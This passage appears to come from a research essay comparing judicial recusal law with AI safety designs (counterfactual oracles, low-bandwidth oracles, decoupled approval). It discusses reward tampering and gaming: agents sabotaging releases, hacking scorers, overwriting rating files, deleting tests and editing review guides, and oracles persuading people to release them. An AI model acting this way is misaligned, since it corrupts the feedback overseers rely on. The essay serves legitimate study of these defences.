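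Officials also have to treat certain other interests as their own, such as those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, any organisation they work for or help to run, and any prospective employer with whom they are negotiating a job. An official negotiating a job isn't yet paid by the prospective employer but has a reason to please it. An AI agent is in a similar position if its developer plans to deploy whichever version scores best.

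The statute does not specify how closely the official's work must be connected to the money. The regulation that fills this gap, described in the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), requires officials to recuse if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their own interests or those the law attributes to them. *Direct and Predictable Effect*, a training page from the health department (HHS), explains this as a close causal link between the decision and its expected effect on the official's finances. An official who owns shares in a drug company and helps decide whether to approve its new drug would clearly meet the test. The page also warns that an effect may look more predictable afterwards than it did at the time, so it advises staff to assume they have a conflict if the other elements are present.

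The Office of Government Ethics can exempt interests that are too remote or too small to matter. Its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for small holdings of securities from $5,000 to $15,000. An official with $10,000 of shares in a company could therefore work on a matter that a judge with one share would have to give up. A court with many judges can work under a rule that strict, but an agency may have only one person who understands a particular contract.

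An official with a larger interest can ask for a waiver. Under section 208, the official must fully disclose the interest to the person responsible for their appointment, who must decide in writing before the work begins. That person can grant the waiver only after concluding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. For members of advisory committees, the appointing official instead weighs the government's need for their services against the potential conflict. Anyone can request a copy of either kind of waiver.

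### The constitutional minimum

Section 455 does not cover state judges, but the Due Process Clause of the Constitution sets a minimum standard for their recusal. An early case, *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), involved a village mayor who also tried people for possessing alcohol. He was paid about $12 extra per case, but only when he convicted, so his pay depended on an outcome he controlled. The Supreme Court held that he should not have judged such cases, even though some mayors would surely have ignored the $12. In 1972 it applied the same principle to a mayor who received none of the fines personally but was responsible for the town budget they went into.

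The most important modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey, a coal company, to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his businesses. Before the appeal, the state held an election for a seat on its highest court. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin replace the sitting justice, which was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote. He then refused three times to step aside from the case, and the state court twice overturned the verdict 3–2, with Benjamin in the majority.

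Two other justices did withdraw before the second decision. One had holidayed with Blankenship on the French Riviera while the case was pending, and another had publicly criticised Blankenship's role in the election. Benjamin, as acting chief justice, chose their replacements.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Benjamin should have recused himself. It asked whether the circumstances would tempt an average judge, and did not find that Benjamin was biased. It gave weight to the size of Blankenship's spending relative to the rest of the campaign and to its timing, since everyone could foresee that the appeal would come before the new justice.

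Benjamin had no money in the case, so a list of his shareholdings would not have revealed the conflict. Blankenship had a great deal of money in it and could not vote, but he had helped to choose Benjamin, who could. The ruling therefore extends recusal to some cases in which the person who can influence the outcome is not the person with a stake in it.

The majority also explained why a judge's own assessment of bias is not enough protection. Benjamin wrote four opinions defending his impartiality, and the majority did not question his sincerity. But judges can misread their own motives, and nobody else can easily check their conclusions. The majority noted that Benjamin alone decided the facts about his alleged bias.

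Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that a "probability" of bias is too vague for judges to apply. The objection is fair, because there is no set limit on campaign spending that a judge can check the way she can check whether she owns a share. The majority replied that the facts were extreme and that the Court's earlier recusal decisions had not produced a flood of motions. It expected that most disputes would be resolved under stricter state codes, without a constitutional ruling.

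### When every judge has the conflict

Recusal requires someone else who can take over. In each of four years from 1976, Congress cancelled or cut a pay rise that senior federal officials, including judges, were due to receive. A group of judges sued, citing the Constitution's ban on reducing judges' pay while they are in office. Every federal judge who might hear the final appeal had a financial stake in the outcome.

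The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980) reviews the usual ways to replace judges who have a conflict of interest. A court can normally assign another judge. The Supreme Court can sit with six of its nine justices, and if too few are free of conflicts, the Chief Justice can send certain appeals to a lower court. Under any of these options, the court hearing the case would still have had a stake in judges' pay.

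The justices therefore relied on the rule of necessity, under which a judge with a conflict must hear a case that nobody else can hear. They traced it to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford could judge his own case because the law provided no other judge. They thought Congress had written section 455 assuming that a replacement would be available. Disqualifying every judge would have left the plaintiffs without a court, which would hardly have been fairer to them than a court with a conflict. The justices then ruled for the judges on two of the four years and for the government on the other two.

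The rule does not excuse a court from looking for a less conflicted judge. The first of the two lawsuits in *Will* went to a trial judge who had been appointed too recently to claim any of the disputed pay. He also heard the second, which concerned later years, and by then he had the same interest as the other judges. The rule remained useful in later disputes of this kind. The Justice Department cited *Will* in its *Reply Brief for the United States* when it asked the Supreme Court to hear another case that judges had brought against the government.

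### How many conflicts judges missed

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had taken part in 685 matters involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *2021 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the judges had broken the rule but noted that federal trial courts received 2.5 million civil cases during the nine years from 2010 to 2018. He calculated a compliance rate of 99.97%.

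That figure is a poor measure of compliance because it counts every case in which the judge had no conflict as a success. If judges had a conflict in 1,370 cases and stepped aside in half of them, they would have complied 50% of the time, but the Chief Justice's calculation would still give 99.97%. Measuring compliance requires the number of cases in which judges correctly recused, which his calculation leaves out. The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases* gives a more useful proportion from the Journal's investigation. About one in five federal trial judges who disclosed individual stocks had heard at least one case in which they had a conflict.

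A minority of the judges were also responsible for most of the lapses. Roberts wrote that 83 of the 131 judges had only one or two each, which he thought were probably oversights. Those judges account for at most 166 matters, so the other 48 must account for at least 519, an average of about eleven each. That looks more like a result of the inadequate training that Roberts blamed for repeated violations than like bad luck.

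About two-thirds of the rulings in these cases favoured the judge's financial interests, according to The Hill. To tell whether this reflects bias, one would need a comparison with judges who own no shares in the companies, because large companies might win about as often before those judges.

Some of the judges said they did not know that a spouse's shares counted, and some said they believed that shares in an account run by a money manager did not, the ABA Journal reports. Others blamed flawed office procedures. After reporters contacted them, 56 judges notified the parties in affected lawsuits, according to The Daily Beast's *131 Judges Broke Law by Overseeing Cases With Conflict of Interest*.

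Johnson and John Newby Parton had already found that 75 judges took part in more than 200 cases between 2009 and 2012 despite owning shares in one of the parties. The courts had software to prevent this at the time, which they had introduced after the Washington Post exposed similar violations in 2006, according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. Such software matches the names on a judge's list of holdings with the names in a case. Roberts acknowledged that it needed to get better at recognising a holding when a judge listed a subsidiary or a ticker symbol, the short code for a stock.

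Much less is known about how well officials comply. As of August, the data service TRAC listed two prosecutions for the 2026 fiscal year under the U.S. Code's section 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The number could be this low because officials nearly always comply, or because prosecutors seldom learn of violations or seldom pursue them.

### The 2022 disclosure law

Before 2022, anyone who wanted to see a judge's financial disclosures had to ask the courts' administrative office, which told the judge who was asking. Lawyers with a case before that judge were therefore reluctant to ask. The reports were also out of date. In February 2022, the latest available covered holdings in 2020.

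Congress responded to the Journal's findings with the *Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act*, which President Biden signed in May 2022. The act requires the courts to publish judges' disclosures in a searchable online database. Judges must also report each purchase or sale of securities above $1,000 within 30 days of learning about it, and no later than 45 days after it happens. A late report can cost the judge $200.

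Judges must recuse themselves over smaller financial interests than they must report. In *The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act*, Diaz and Alagna (2023) give the example of a judge whose ten-year-old daughter received $50 of stock as a birthday present. The judge must step aside from the company's cases but does not have to report the stock, so nobody searching the database would find the conflict.

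Searching for the larger holdings can be awkward too. Soon after the database opened, Fix the Court (2022), a group that campaigns for more openness in the federal courts, found 32 judges who appeared to own Amazon stock. It had to search for both "Amazon" and the ticker "AMZN", because searching for the company's name alone would have missed six of them. The group also noted that the reports largely depend on judges' honesty and care, so the law made self-reporting faster and easier to inspect but did not replace it.

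Johnson proposes requiring lawyers to declare at the start of every case that they have checked the judge's recent disclosures. Because every lawyer would have to do this, a judge could not hold it against any of them. Renee Knake Jefferson, a professor of legal ethics, wants judges to explain their recusal decisions in writing, which would give later judges reasoning to follow.

### The cost of stepping aside too often

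Judges and officials would miss fewer conflicts if they withdrew whenever they were in doubt, but recusal disrupts work. A new judge has to learn the case from the beginning, and an agency may lose the employee who knows most about a contract. A guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, therefore weighs a judge's duty to disqualify against a duty to decide.

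Parties can also use recusal to remove judges they dislike. Justice Antonin Scalia warned of this in his *Caperton* dissent, arguing that the ruling would give lawyers another litigation tactic. The majority was trying to limit a party's influence over who decides its case, but making it easier to force a judge out increases that influence.

A judge might also step aside merely to avoid an unpleasant case. Sempere and Lawsen's result implies that an AI forecaster has a similar reason to avoid uncertain questions, so it would be unwise to let the forecaster recuse itself whenever it claims to be in doubt.

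The strictness of a recusal rule should depend largely on how hard the person is to replace. Like a judge, an AI agent is usually easy to replace, because another model can take over quickly if it has the agent's notes and access. This favours a strict rule with few exceptions, at least if the replacement does not have the same conflict.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Bright-line recusal rules should transfer well to AI agents. A company could list the events on which it scores each agent and the systems that can affect each event. Software could then refuse an agent access to a release's log whenever the agent's forecast of that release counts towards its score. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent was likely to misbehave, just as nobody has to decide whether a judge who owns a single share in a party is likely to be biased.

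Developers would face a different difficulty in compiling a recusal list for an AI agent. Courts know which cases a judge controls but struggle to find out what the judge owns. A developer knows which events it scores, because it wrote the scoring code, but may not know everything the agent can influence. It might miss a conflict because it has forgotten about a script that can also write to the release log.

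Recusal law also lists relationships in which people commonly share interests, such as family and employment, and applies the rule to all of them, regardless of whether a particular judge cares about a spouse's money. A developer could do the same for agents that share a reward, and perhaps for copies of one model.

Waivers could work too. If only one agent knows the code well enough to finish the release, the company might let it keep both the work and the score. As section 208 requires, someone other than the agent should make the decision in advance, with full information, and leave a written record. That person should not benefit from the agent's score. Full information would be the hardest requirement to meet, because the person needs to understand what the agent could do to the release and cannot rely on the agent alone to explain it.

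Self-reporting is much less likely to carry over to AI agents. A judge who hides a shareholding risks public embarrassment, and an official who does so risks a criminal conviction. These risks did not prevent the lapses the Journal found, but they probably explain why 56 judges wrote to the parties after the newspaper contacted them. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. A developer can penalise it in training for failing to declare a conflict, but only if someone detects the failure, so an agent that has learned to conceal conflicts well would escape the penalty. The person who signs a waiver does have a career to lose, which is a good reason to require their name on it.

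## Counterfactual oracles, which are rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

When a judge steps aside, a colleague decides the case. A company that has trained an AI system to forecast usually wants that system's answer, so it needs to remove the conflict of interest without replacing the forecaster. One way is to score only the forecasts that nobody will ever read, since those cannot change the outcome. A forecast that people will read may change the outcome, but the forecaster gets no score for it, so it never has both a stake in an outcome and influence over it.

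In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned this idea into a training design for oracles, which are AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that picks whatever answer brings the most reward. They also assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement, which earns the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle of this kind would always give that answer. Its operators could remove the incentive by switching it off, unrewarded, before they read anything, but then it would have no incentive to answer correctly.

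### How the reward works

Suppose the question is about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers with a number o. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. In most cases the operators shut the oracle down with zero reward and read the answer afterwards. With some small probability there is an *erasure event*, E, and nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, looks up F in a source chosen in advance and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule, S. The reward is therefore

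R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle answers before it can know the result of the draw, so the best it can do is maximise its expected reward. If S is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², the expected reward is

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (o − E(F | E))²].

Here P(E) is the chance of an erasure, and E(F | E) and Var(F | E) are the mean and variance of F when the answer stays hidden. The last term is zero only if o = E(F | E), so the best answer is the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. A low chance of erasure brings the expected reward closer to zero but does not change which answer is best.

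The variance term corresponds to *p*(1 − *p*) in the Brier loss. The release agent could reduce *p*(1 − *p*) by sabotage, but the oracle cannot reduce the variance term, because an unread answer has no effect on F. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not. Only the second copy affects the reward, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by influencing the first.

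In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) describes the design in more familiar machine-learning terms. The developer keeps training the model while people use it, but only on a random sample of questions. An erasure means that a question was selected for that sample.

### The 26 fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by having a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and a company's profit was 0.7 times its undisturbed profit plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody saw.

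Take the company with an undisturbed profit of 6. If the network publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. Only one published forecast would be accurate. It has to satisfy

x = 4.2 + 0.6x,

which gives 10.5. This is a self-fulfilling forecast, meaning one that is accurate given that it was made. A developer who kept correcting the network with published results would move it from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually to 10.5.

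In the experiment, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, while the error on published ones did not. Under the experiment's rule, when a forecast of a company's undisturbed profit is published, the company's actual profit is always 30% above that forecast. If the network publishes every company's undisturbed profit, its mean squared error is about 19, a typical miss of about 4.4. Further training would not reduce this error, because the network is already accurate on the task it is trained for. The experiment illustrates what such a system learns, but it does not test safety, because a network that can only output a profit figure has no way to manipulate anyone.

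### Which forecast the reader needs

The lower forecast is sometimes more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want someone to act on the forecast and make it wrong. A hospital that asks which patients will be readmitted wants to know who would come back without extra care. But a supplier deciding how much to sell to the company in the example wants to know what the company will actually earn, so 6 is the wrong forecast for that purpose.

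Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to this design because the premise that nobody reads the answer is false once someone has read it. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes what would have happened if nobody had read it. Asking instead for a self-fulfilling forecast creates a different problem, because there may be several. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number the correct one. An oracle that picks one of these forecasts therefore influences whether her company succeeds.

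Heitzig proposes that the oracle report the smallest set of values that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. In simple cases this is a range from the outcome if the oracle gives no answer to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated correction would reach. For the company above, it would be 6 to 10.5. This fixed rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it gives the supplier a rather wide range. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, and Heitzig leaves open how to train it to do that.

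An easier improvement is to ask for two forecasts, one for when the answer is hidden and one for when it is published. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a predictor that receives a special message whenever its answer is going to be hidden. Comparing its forecasts with and without the message shows how much publication would change the outcome. For the company, the two forecasts would be 6 and 10.5. The operators might not want to act on the second number, but a large gap would be a sign that the question is risky.

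### The cost of hiding answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke do not say how often to hide an answer. If 1% of answers are hidden, a developer who needs 5,000 scored outcomes has to ask about 500,000 questions. Users can read the other 495,000 answers, but the oracle learns nothing from them. At a thousand questions a day, this would take 500 days. If a third of the hidden questions had no retrievable result, as happened in the FutureWorld project, the total would rise to about 750,000 questions.

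Hiding 10% of answers would cut the number of questions required to 50,000. Users would still lose 5,000 answers, but that would be one in ten instead of one in a hundred. That may be tolerable for tomorrow's temperature in Dallas but not for a hurricane warning.

Some questions also require expensive work when the answer is hidden. If the question is whether a medical treatment will succeed, somebody has to give the treatment in the hidden cases, or there will be no outcome to score. *Contest*, a 2019 forum post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, gives an example about funding research. A funder wants to know which of a million projects to support. It commits to choosing two teams at random in the hidden cases, paying both for a year and comparing the results. The oracle can then predict which team would beat the others most consistently. The funder usually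 gets advice, but occasionally has to pay for a year of randomly chosen research.

This drawback looks smaller when scoring is expensive. If an expert has to grade each answer by hand, no developer would grade all of them anyway, and grading a random 1% might be normal. A developer could also train the model on closed questions first and use hidden answers only to keep it up to date.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids this loss by erasing answers only within the system's planning. The system works out which answer would be best if nobody read it, and people then read every answer. But the system uses its own model to predict what would happen if the answer went unread, and without cases where answers really are hidden, nobody can check those predictions against actual outcomes.

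### Keeping the draw random and the scorer secure

Paul Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the draw that decides which cases are scored should come after the answer. If any case might be scored and the model cannot predict which, the scored cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A model that behaves well in the scored cases should then behave well in the others.

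This argument fails if the operators interfere with the draw, for instance by refusing to hide answers to urgent questions. The oracle could then learn that urgent questions are never scored, and training would do little to determine how it answers them. The oracle must not be able to affect the draw either. With the negative squared error, the best possible score is zero, which is also what the oracle gets for a published answer. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore do best by ensuring that its answers were never scored.

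The automatic scorer has to be secure as well. Wei Dai originally argued in the post that tampering could not happen if the only system that saw a hidden answer was one measuring its distance from the true outcome. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied that the scorer is still a physical machine that the oracle's answers can affect. In his view, making the scorer hard to hack is no different from trying to confine a system looking for ways to hurt its operators.

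Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a model to reduce its error, would not train the oracle to hack the scorer. Whether the oracle might do so anyway depends on what aims it picked up in training, which researchers call the problem of inner alignment. Wei Dai then noticed that the scores don't show which aim the oracle has, because an oracle that aims for a small error and one that aims for a small *recorded* error behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper. Even the first might change the outcome to match its answer if it escaped confinement. Wei Dai concluded that the design needs an oracle that acts as though it could not influence the outcome, even when it can, and that this is a rather unnatural kind of agent to train.

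For the reason Christiano gives, the design is safer than one in which tampering regularly earns reward. But his reason concerns the incentive, while Turner was worried about a motive that the oracle might have acquired by accident, and hiding the answer doesn't address that motive.

### Oracles that care about later questions

The design also requires the oracle to optimize only its score on the current question. Otherwise, as Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that maximized total accuracy would do best if people asked easy questions in rapid succession, while one that minimized total error would do best if people stopped asking. Either could use its published answers, which carry no reward themselves, to steer people towards the outcome that improves its score.

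In the comments on Wei Dai's post, researchers disagreed about how likely training is to produce such an oracle. Ofer imagined a procedure that scrambles the model whenever it fails a question and leaves it alone when it succeeds. Any model that went unscrambled for long would be one whose behaviour also led to success on future questions. Christiano replied that common training methods instead mostly optimise each episode (the stretch of interaction over which the reward is added up) separately. Wei Dai thought that gradient descent would actively remove any tendency to sacrifice accuracy now for an easier question later, because doing so increases the current error.

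Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, was less confident. He thought an agent that optimizes for the future in general might be simpler, and so easier for training to find, than one that stops at an artificial boundary. In the toy games of Krueger and colleagues, myopic training usually worked, but not with every learning algorithm, which partly supports both views. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that scoring one question at a time is enough.

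### A second oracle with the same question

When an answer is hidden, people will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow this rule, since they could easily ask the same thing in different words.

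The problem can also arise when everyone follows the rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices for the case where nobody reads its own forecast but people read the other one.

The fictional companies can show how much damage this does. Suppose that two firms forecast the company with an undisturbed profit of 6 and that each hides 1% of its answers at random. When one firm hides its forecast, the other's is public 99% of the time, and the company's profit responds to it. If both oracles settle on the same forecast x, then

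x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives about 10.4. This is almost the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, even though both firms have followed the design correctly. They could get back to 6 by sharing one random draw, so that both forecasts disappear together, but competitors may not agree to that or even know about each other's oracles.

### Manipulative messages in the hidden world

A stranger problem with oracles that forecast text came up in the comments on *Contest*. One entrant suggested asking an oracle to predict the most popular future posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, so that researchers could read them early. Someone asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. An accurate oracle would reproduce the manipulative posts. The entrant replied that a research team could use a private forum instead.

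Another entrant proposed asking the oracle for the message that the user would write a week later if the oracle stayed silent, and then found a flaw in the idea. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message itself. The oracle would then deliver the message to people in a world where the hostile AI did not yet exist, and the message might persuade them to build it. If many oracles made overlapping forecasts, they could relay such a message from decades in the future.

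The commenters worked out a partial remedy in which operators would stop using oracles after an erasure until the forecast period had ended, with "erasure insurance" to compensate their clients. This would break the chain, but a message could still travel back through a single forecast. Another commenter pointed out that the hostile AI would need an odd motive, because it would have to give something up in its own world to gain power in one it would never see. The version with forum posts needs no such motive, since anyone who expects an oracle to forecast a website has a reason to put misleading material there.

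### Low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is scored on every answer, and people can read them all, but it has to choose each answer from a short list that the operators believe to be safe. In the extreme case it can only say yes or no, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. Unlike the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, its forecasts are about a world in which people read them.

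However, the oracle still has a stake in the outcome and influence over it. Suppose it has to name the most profitable of the 26 companies, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. If no company were named, the best would earn 25, but naming any company that would otherwise earn 20 or more would lift its profit above 25. Six answers would therefore be correct, and the oracle in effect decides which company comes first. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where giving an answer does not change which answer is best.

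The length limit is also hard to maintain with several oracles. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs a ten-bit reply. If the operators trust only five-bit replies, they might ask two oracles for half the answer each. But if nobody can check either half separately, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the operators can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

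### When the forecaster also acts

Both designs are meant for systems that only answer questions. Hiding the release agent's forecast doesn't remove its access to the code. Scoring only 1% of its forecasts divides every expected loss by a hundred, so sabotage still scores about twelve times better than leaving the release alone. Because the agent has to act without knowing which forecasts will count, it would have a reason to sabotage every release, including the 99% whose forecasts are never scored.

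An agent might interfere with an outcome even if its training never rewarded interference. Rubi and Johannes compare a model that reports its best estimate with one that aims for its forecast to turn out correct. The two score equally well on past events, because neither can change them. But if the second model had access to the code after filing a forecast, it would push the release towards what it had predicted.

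The company could also use the random draw to decide who does the work. The agent would forecast before touching the release, and if the draw hid its forecast, the company would give the work to somebody else. The agent would then have no influence over any release it was scored on. But it would learn to forecast how releases turn out without its help, so it might report 0.6 for a release whose chance of success its work then raises to 0.95.

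Armstrong's 2019 post suggests doing something similar by calculation. The developer lists the routes by which the agent must not influence its score and chooses a default action, such as leaving the release alone. The agent then picks the action *a* that maximises

Σᵢ P(b = βᵢ | *â*) · E(S | b = βᵢ, *a*),

where *â* is the default action, b stands for the banned routes and the βᵢ are the states they could be in. In other words, the agent evaluates each action as if the banned routes were in the state that the default action would have produced. If the banned route is whether the software ships, the chance of shipping in this calculation stays at 0.6 whatever the agent does to the code. Forecasting 0.6 then has the same expected loss whether it helps, sabotages or does nothing.

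This removes the reward for sabotage, but also any reward for helping, so the company would have to reward the work separately. Training methods for agents that take actions often use another approach, such as giving feedback on an action the agent did not take. Armstrong's method also needs a good estimate of what would have happened under the default action, which is hard to get for a release the agent has already been working on for weeks. And it covers only the routes the developer has thought to list. If the score depends on the release log and the developer lists only the code, the agent can still improve its score by editing the log.

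## Decoupled approval, which separates the action taken from the action judged

For an agent that acts as well as forecasts, such as the release agent, a company could base rewards on a supervisor's opinion of the agent's actions instead of on outcomes. The agent would then have a stake in the supervisor's opinion rather than in whether the software ships, and it may be able to influence that opinion or the file that records it.

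*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for agents that can influence their own ratings. At each step, the agent takes one action while the supervisor rates another, which the agent has drawn independently. Training uses only the rating. If the action taken falsifies the rating, the false rating goes to whichever action the supervisor was rating, so tampering gets no special credit.

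### A model of corrupted feedback

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that feedback reaches the agent intact. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, set out a model without that assumption, the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for doing what the designer intended. The new model adds a question and an unreliable answer. In state *s*, the agent takes action *a* and asks about action *k*. The supervisor's true feedback is δ(*s*, *k*). Meanwhile the action moves the world to a new state *s*′, and the agent receives

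*d̃* = *c*(*s*′, *k*, δ(*s*, *k*)).

The corruption function *c* describes what happens to feedback before it reaches the agent. Because *c* depends on *s*′, the agent's action can change the feedback it receives.

Corruption in this model can also happen inside the supervisor. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user becomes easier to please and the ratings rise. This counts as corruption because the true feedback reflects what the user wanted before the assistant interfered.

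In decoupled approval, the feedback is a number for how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. Since the supervisor has already thought about the future, the algorithm can treat each step separately and ignore later rewards. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state and depends on adjustable parameters θ. At every step it draws *a* and *k* independently from the same policy, carries out *a*, asks about *k*, and updates its parameters by

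θ ← θ + α *d̃* ∇ log π(*k* | *s*).

Here α sets the size of the update, and the gradient term is the change in θ that makes *k* more likely. A high rating therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the action it asked about. If *k* always equaled *a*, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method with approval as the reward.

A simpler safeguard would be to have the supervisor rate each action before the agent takes it, so that the action can't affect its own rating, but the agent would then have to wait for a person at every step. If the action judged is drawn independently of the action taken, the supervisor can answer later.

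### Two actions and a false record

Suppose the release agent can either fix a failing test or overwrite the ratings file so that the next reading is 10, the maximum. The supervisor would rate fixing the test at 6 and overwriting the file at 2. The table shows the rating the agent reads in each case.

| Action taken | Reading if the question is about fixing | Reading if the question is about overwriting |
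|---|---|---|
| Fix the test | 6 | 2 |
| Overwrite the file | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning always uses the rating of the action just taken, so the agent receives a 6 for fixing and a 10 for overwriting, and learns to overwrite.

Under decoupling, let *q* be the probability that the agent overwrites the file. The average readings are

fixing: 6(1 − *q*) + 10*q*

overwriting: 2(1 − *q*) + 10*q*.

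The false readings add the same 10*q* to both averages, so fixing the test still averages 4(1 − *q*) more. If the agent starts by choosing each action half the time, the averages are 8 and 6, and training moves it towards fixing the test. As it overwrites less often, the gap widens towards 4.

The gap is small when the agent already overwrites most of the time. At *q* = 0.9, the averages are 9.6 and 9.2. An agent that always overwrites learns nothing, because every reading is 10.

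The proofs by Uesato and colleagues rule out this loss of information. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to the reading whichever action the question is about, so that *c*(*s*′, *k*, *d*) = *d* + *c*ₛ′. If overwriting added 8 to the reading instead of setting it to 10, the averages would be 6 + 8*q* and 2 + 8*q*, and the gap would be 4 for every *q*. In general, the expected update (leaving out α) is

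E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*ₛ′) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*ₛ′] · E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)].

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws *k* independently of the action that led to *s*′. The product's second factor is zero because probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total. This leaves the update that honest feedback would have produced.

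This result holds only on average. Whenever the agent overwrites the file and happens to ask about overwriting, the resulting update reinforces tampering. These errors cancel over many draws, and larger corruptions take more draws to cancel.

Uesato and colleagues also found that drawing the action taken and the action judged independently at each step is not always enough. They tested a version of the method based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, on a problem with two actions. The supervisor's approval was 1 for the desired action and 0 for the other, but taking that other action tampered with the approval signal, adding 10 to any reading. During periods when the agent often tampered, it also often asked about tampering, so the inflated readings went mostly to the tampering action. The agent favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps in only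 15% of runs. That share rose to 98% with a correction that gives larger updates to actions the agent seldom asks about, and was zero without decoupling.

### Tampering that raises its own rating

The method can fail when an action raises the rating of that action in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. Suppose the release agent can delete the failing test and also add a line to the company's review guide saying that deleting unreliable tests is good practice. A supervisor who follows the guide now rates deletion at 10 instead of 2, while her rating of fixing the test stays at 6. The average readings are then

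fixing: 6

deleting: 2(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 2 + 8*q*,

where *q* is now the probability of deleting the test. Deletion comes out ahead once *q* exceeds 0.5. Training would discourage an agent that seldom deletes tests from doing so, but encourage one that already does it most of the time. On a scale without a maximum, an edit that added 80 to the rating of deletion would tip the balance at a probability of only 5%.

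This calculation assumes someone removes the line after each step. If the line stays in the guide, a single edit is enough, because every later question about deletion gets a 10.

Persuasion often works this way. Flattery might put a supervisor in a good mood and raise all her ratings about equally, which decoupling can handle. But an argument for one shortcut mostly raises her opinion of that shortcut. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee would still hold if such actions were rare enough, but they did not prove it.

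Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the method in the Alignment Newsletter. He liked that the supervisor does not have to recognise tampering. She only has to see that rewriting a file of ratings does nothing for the user, and withhold approval. But he pointed out that the method works by not reinforcing tampering after the agent has tried it. That helps if each attempt does a little damage, but not if the first attempt permanently replaces the code that computes the reward.

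### Apples and movable blocks

DeepMind researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent can physically move the objects that store its feedback. Typically, the distance between two blocks along one axis represents the current number. The reward has no protected channel. Pushing one block makes the next reading wrong, while pushing the other makes all later readings in the episode wrong.

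In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10 points, which ends the episode. A neural network trained on the task with protected rewards replaced the supervisor and did not penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

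| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
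| Protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

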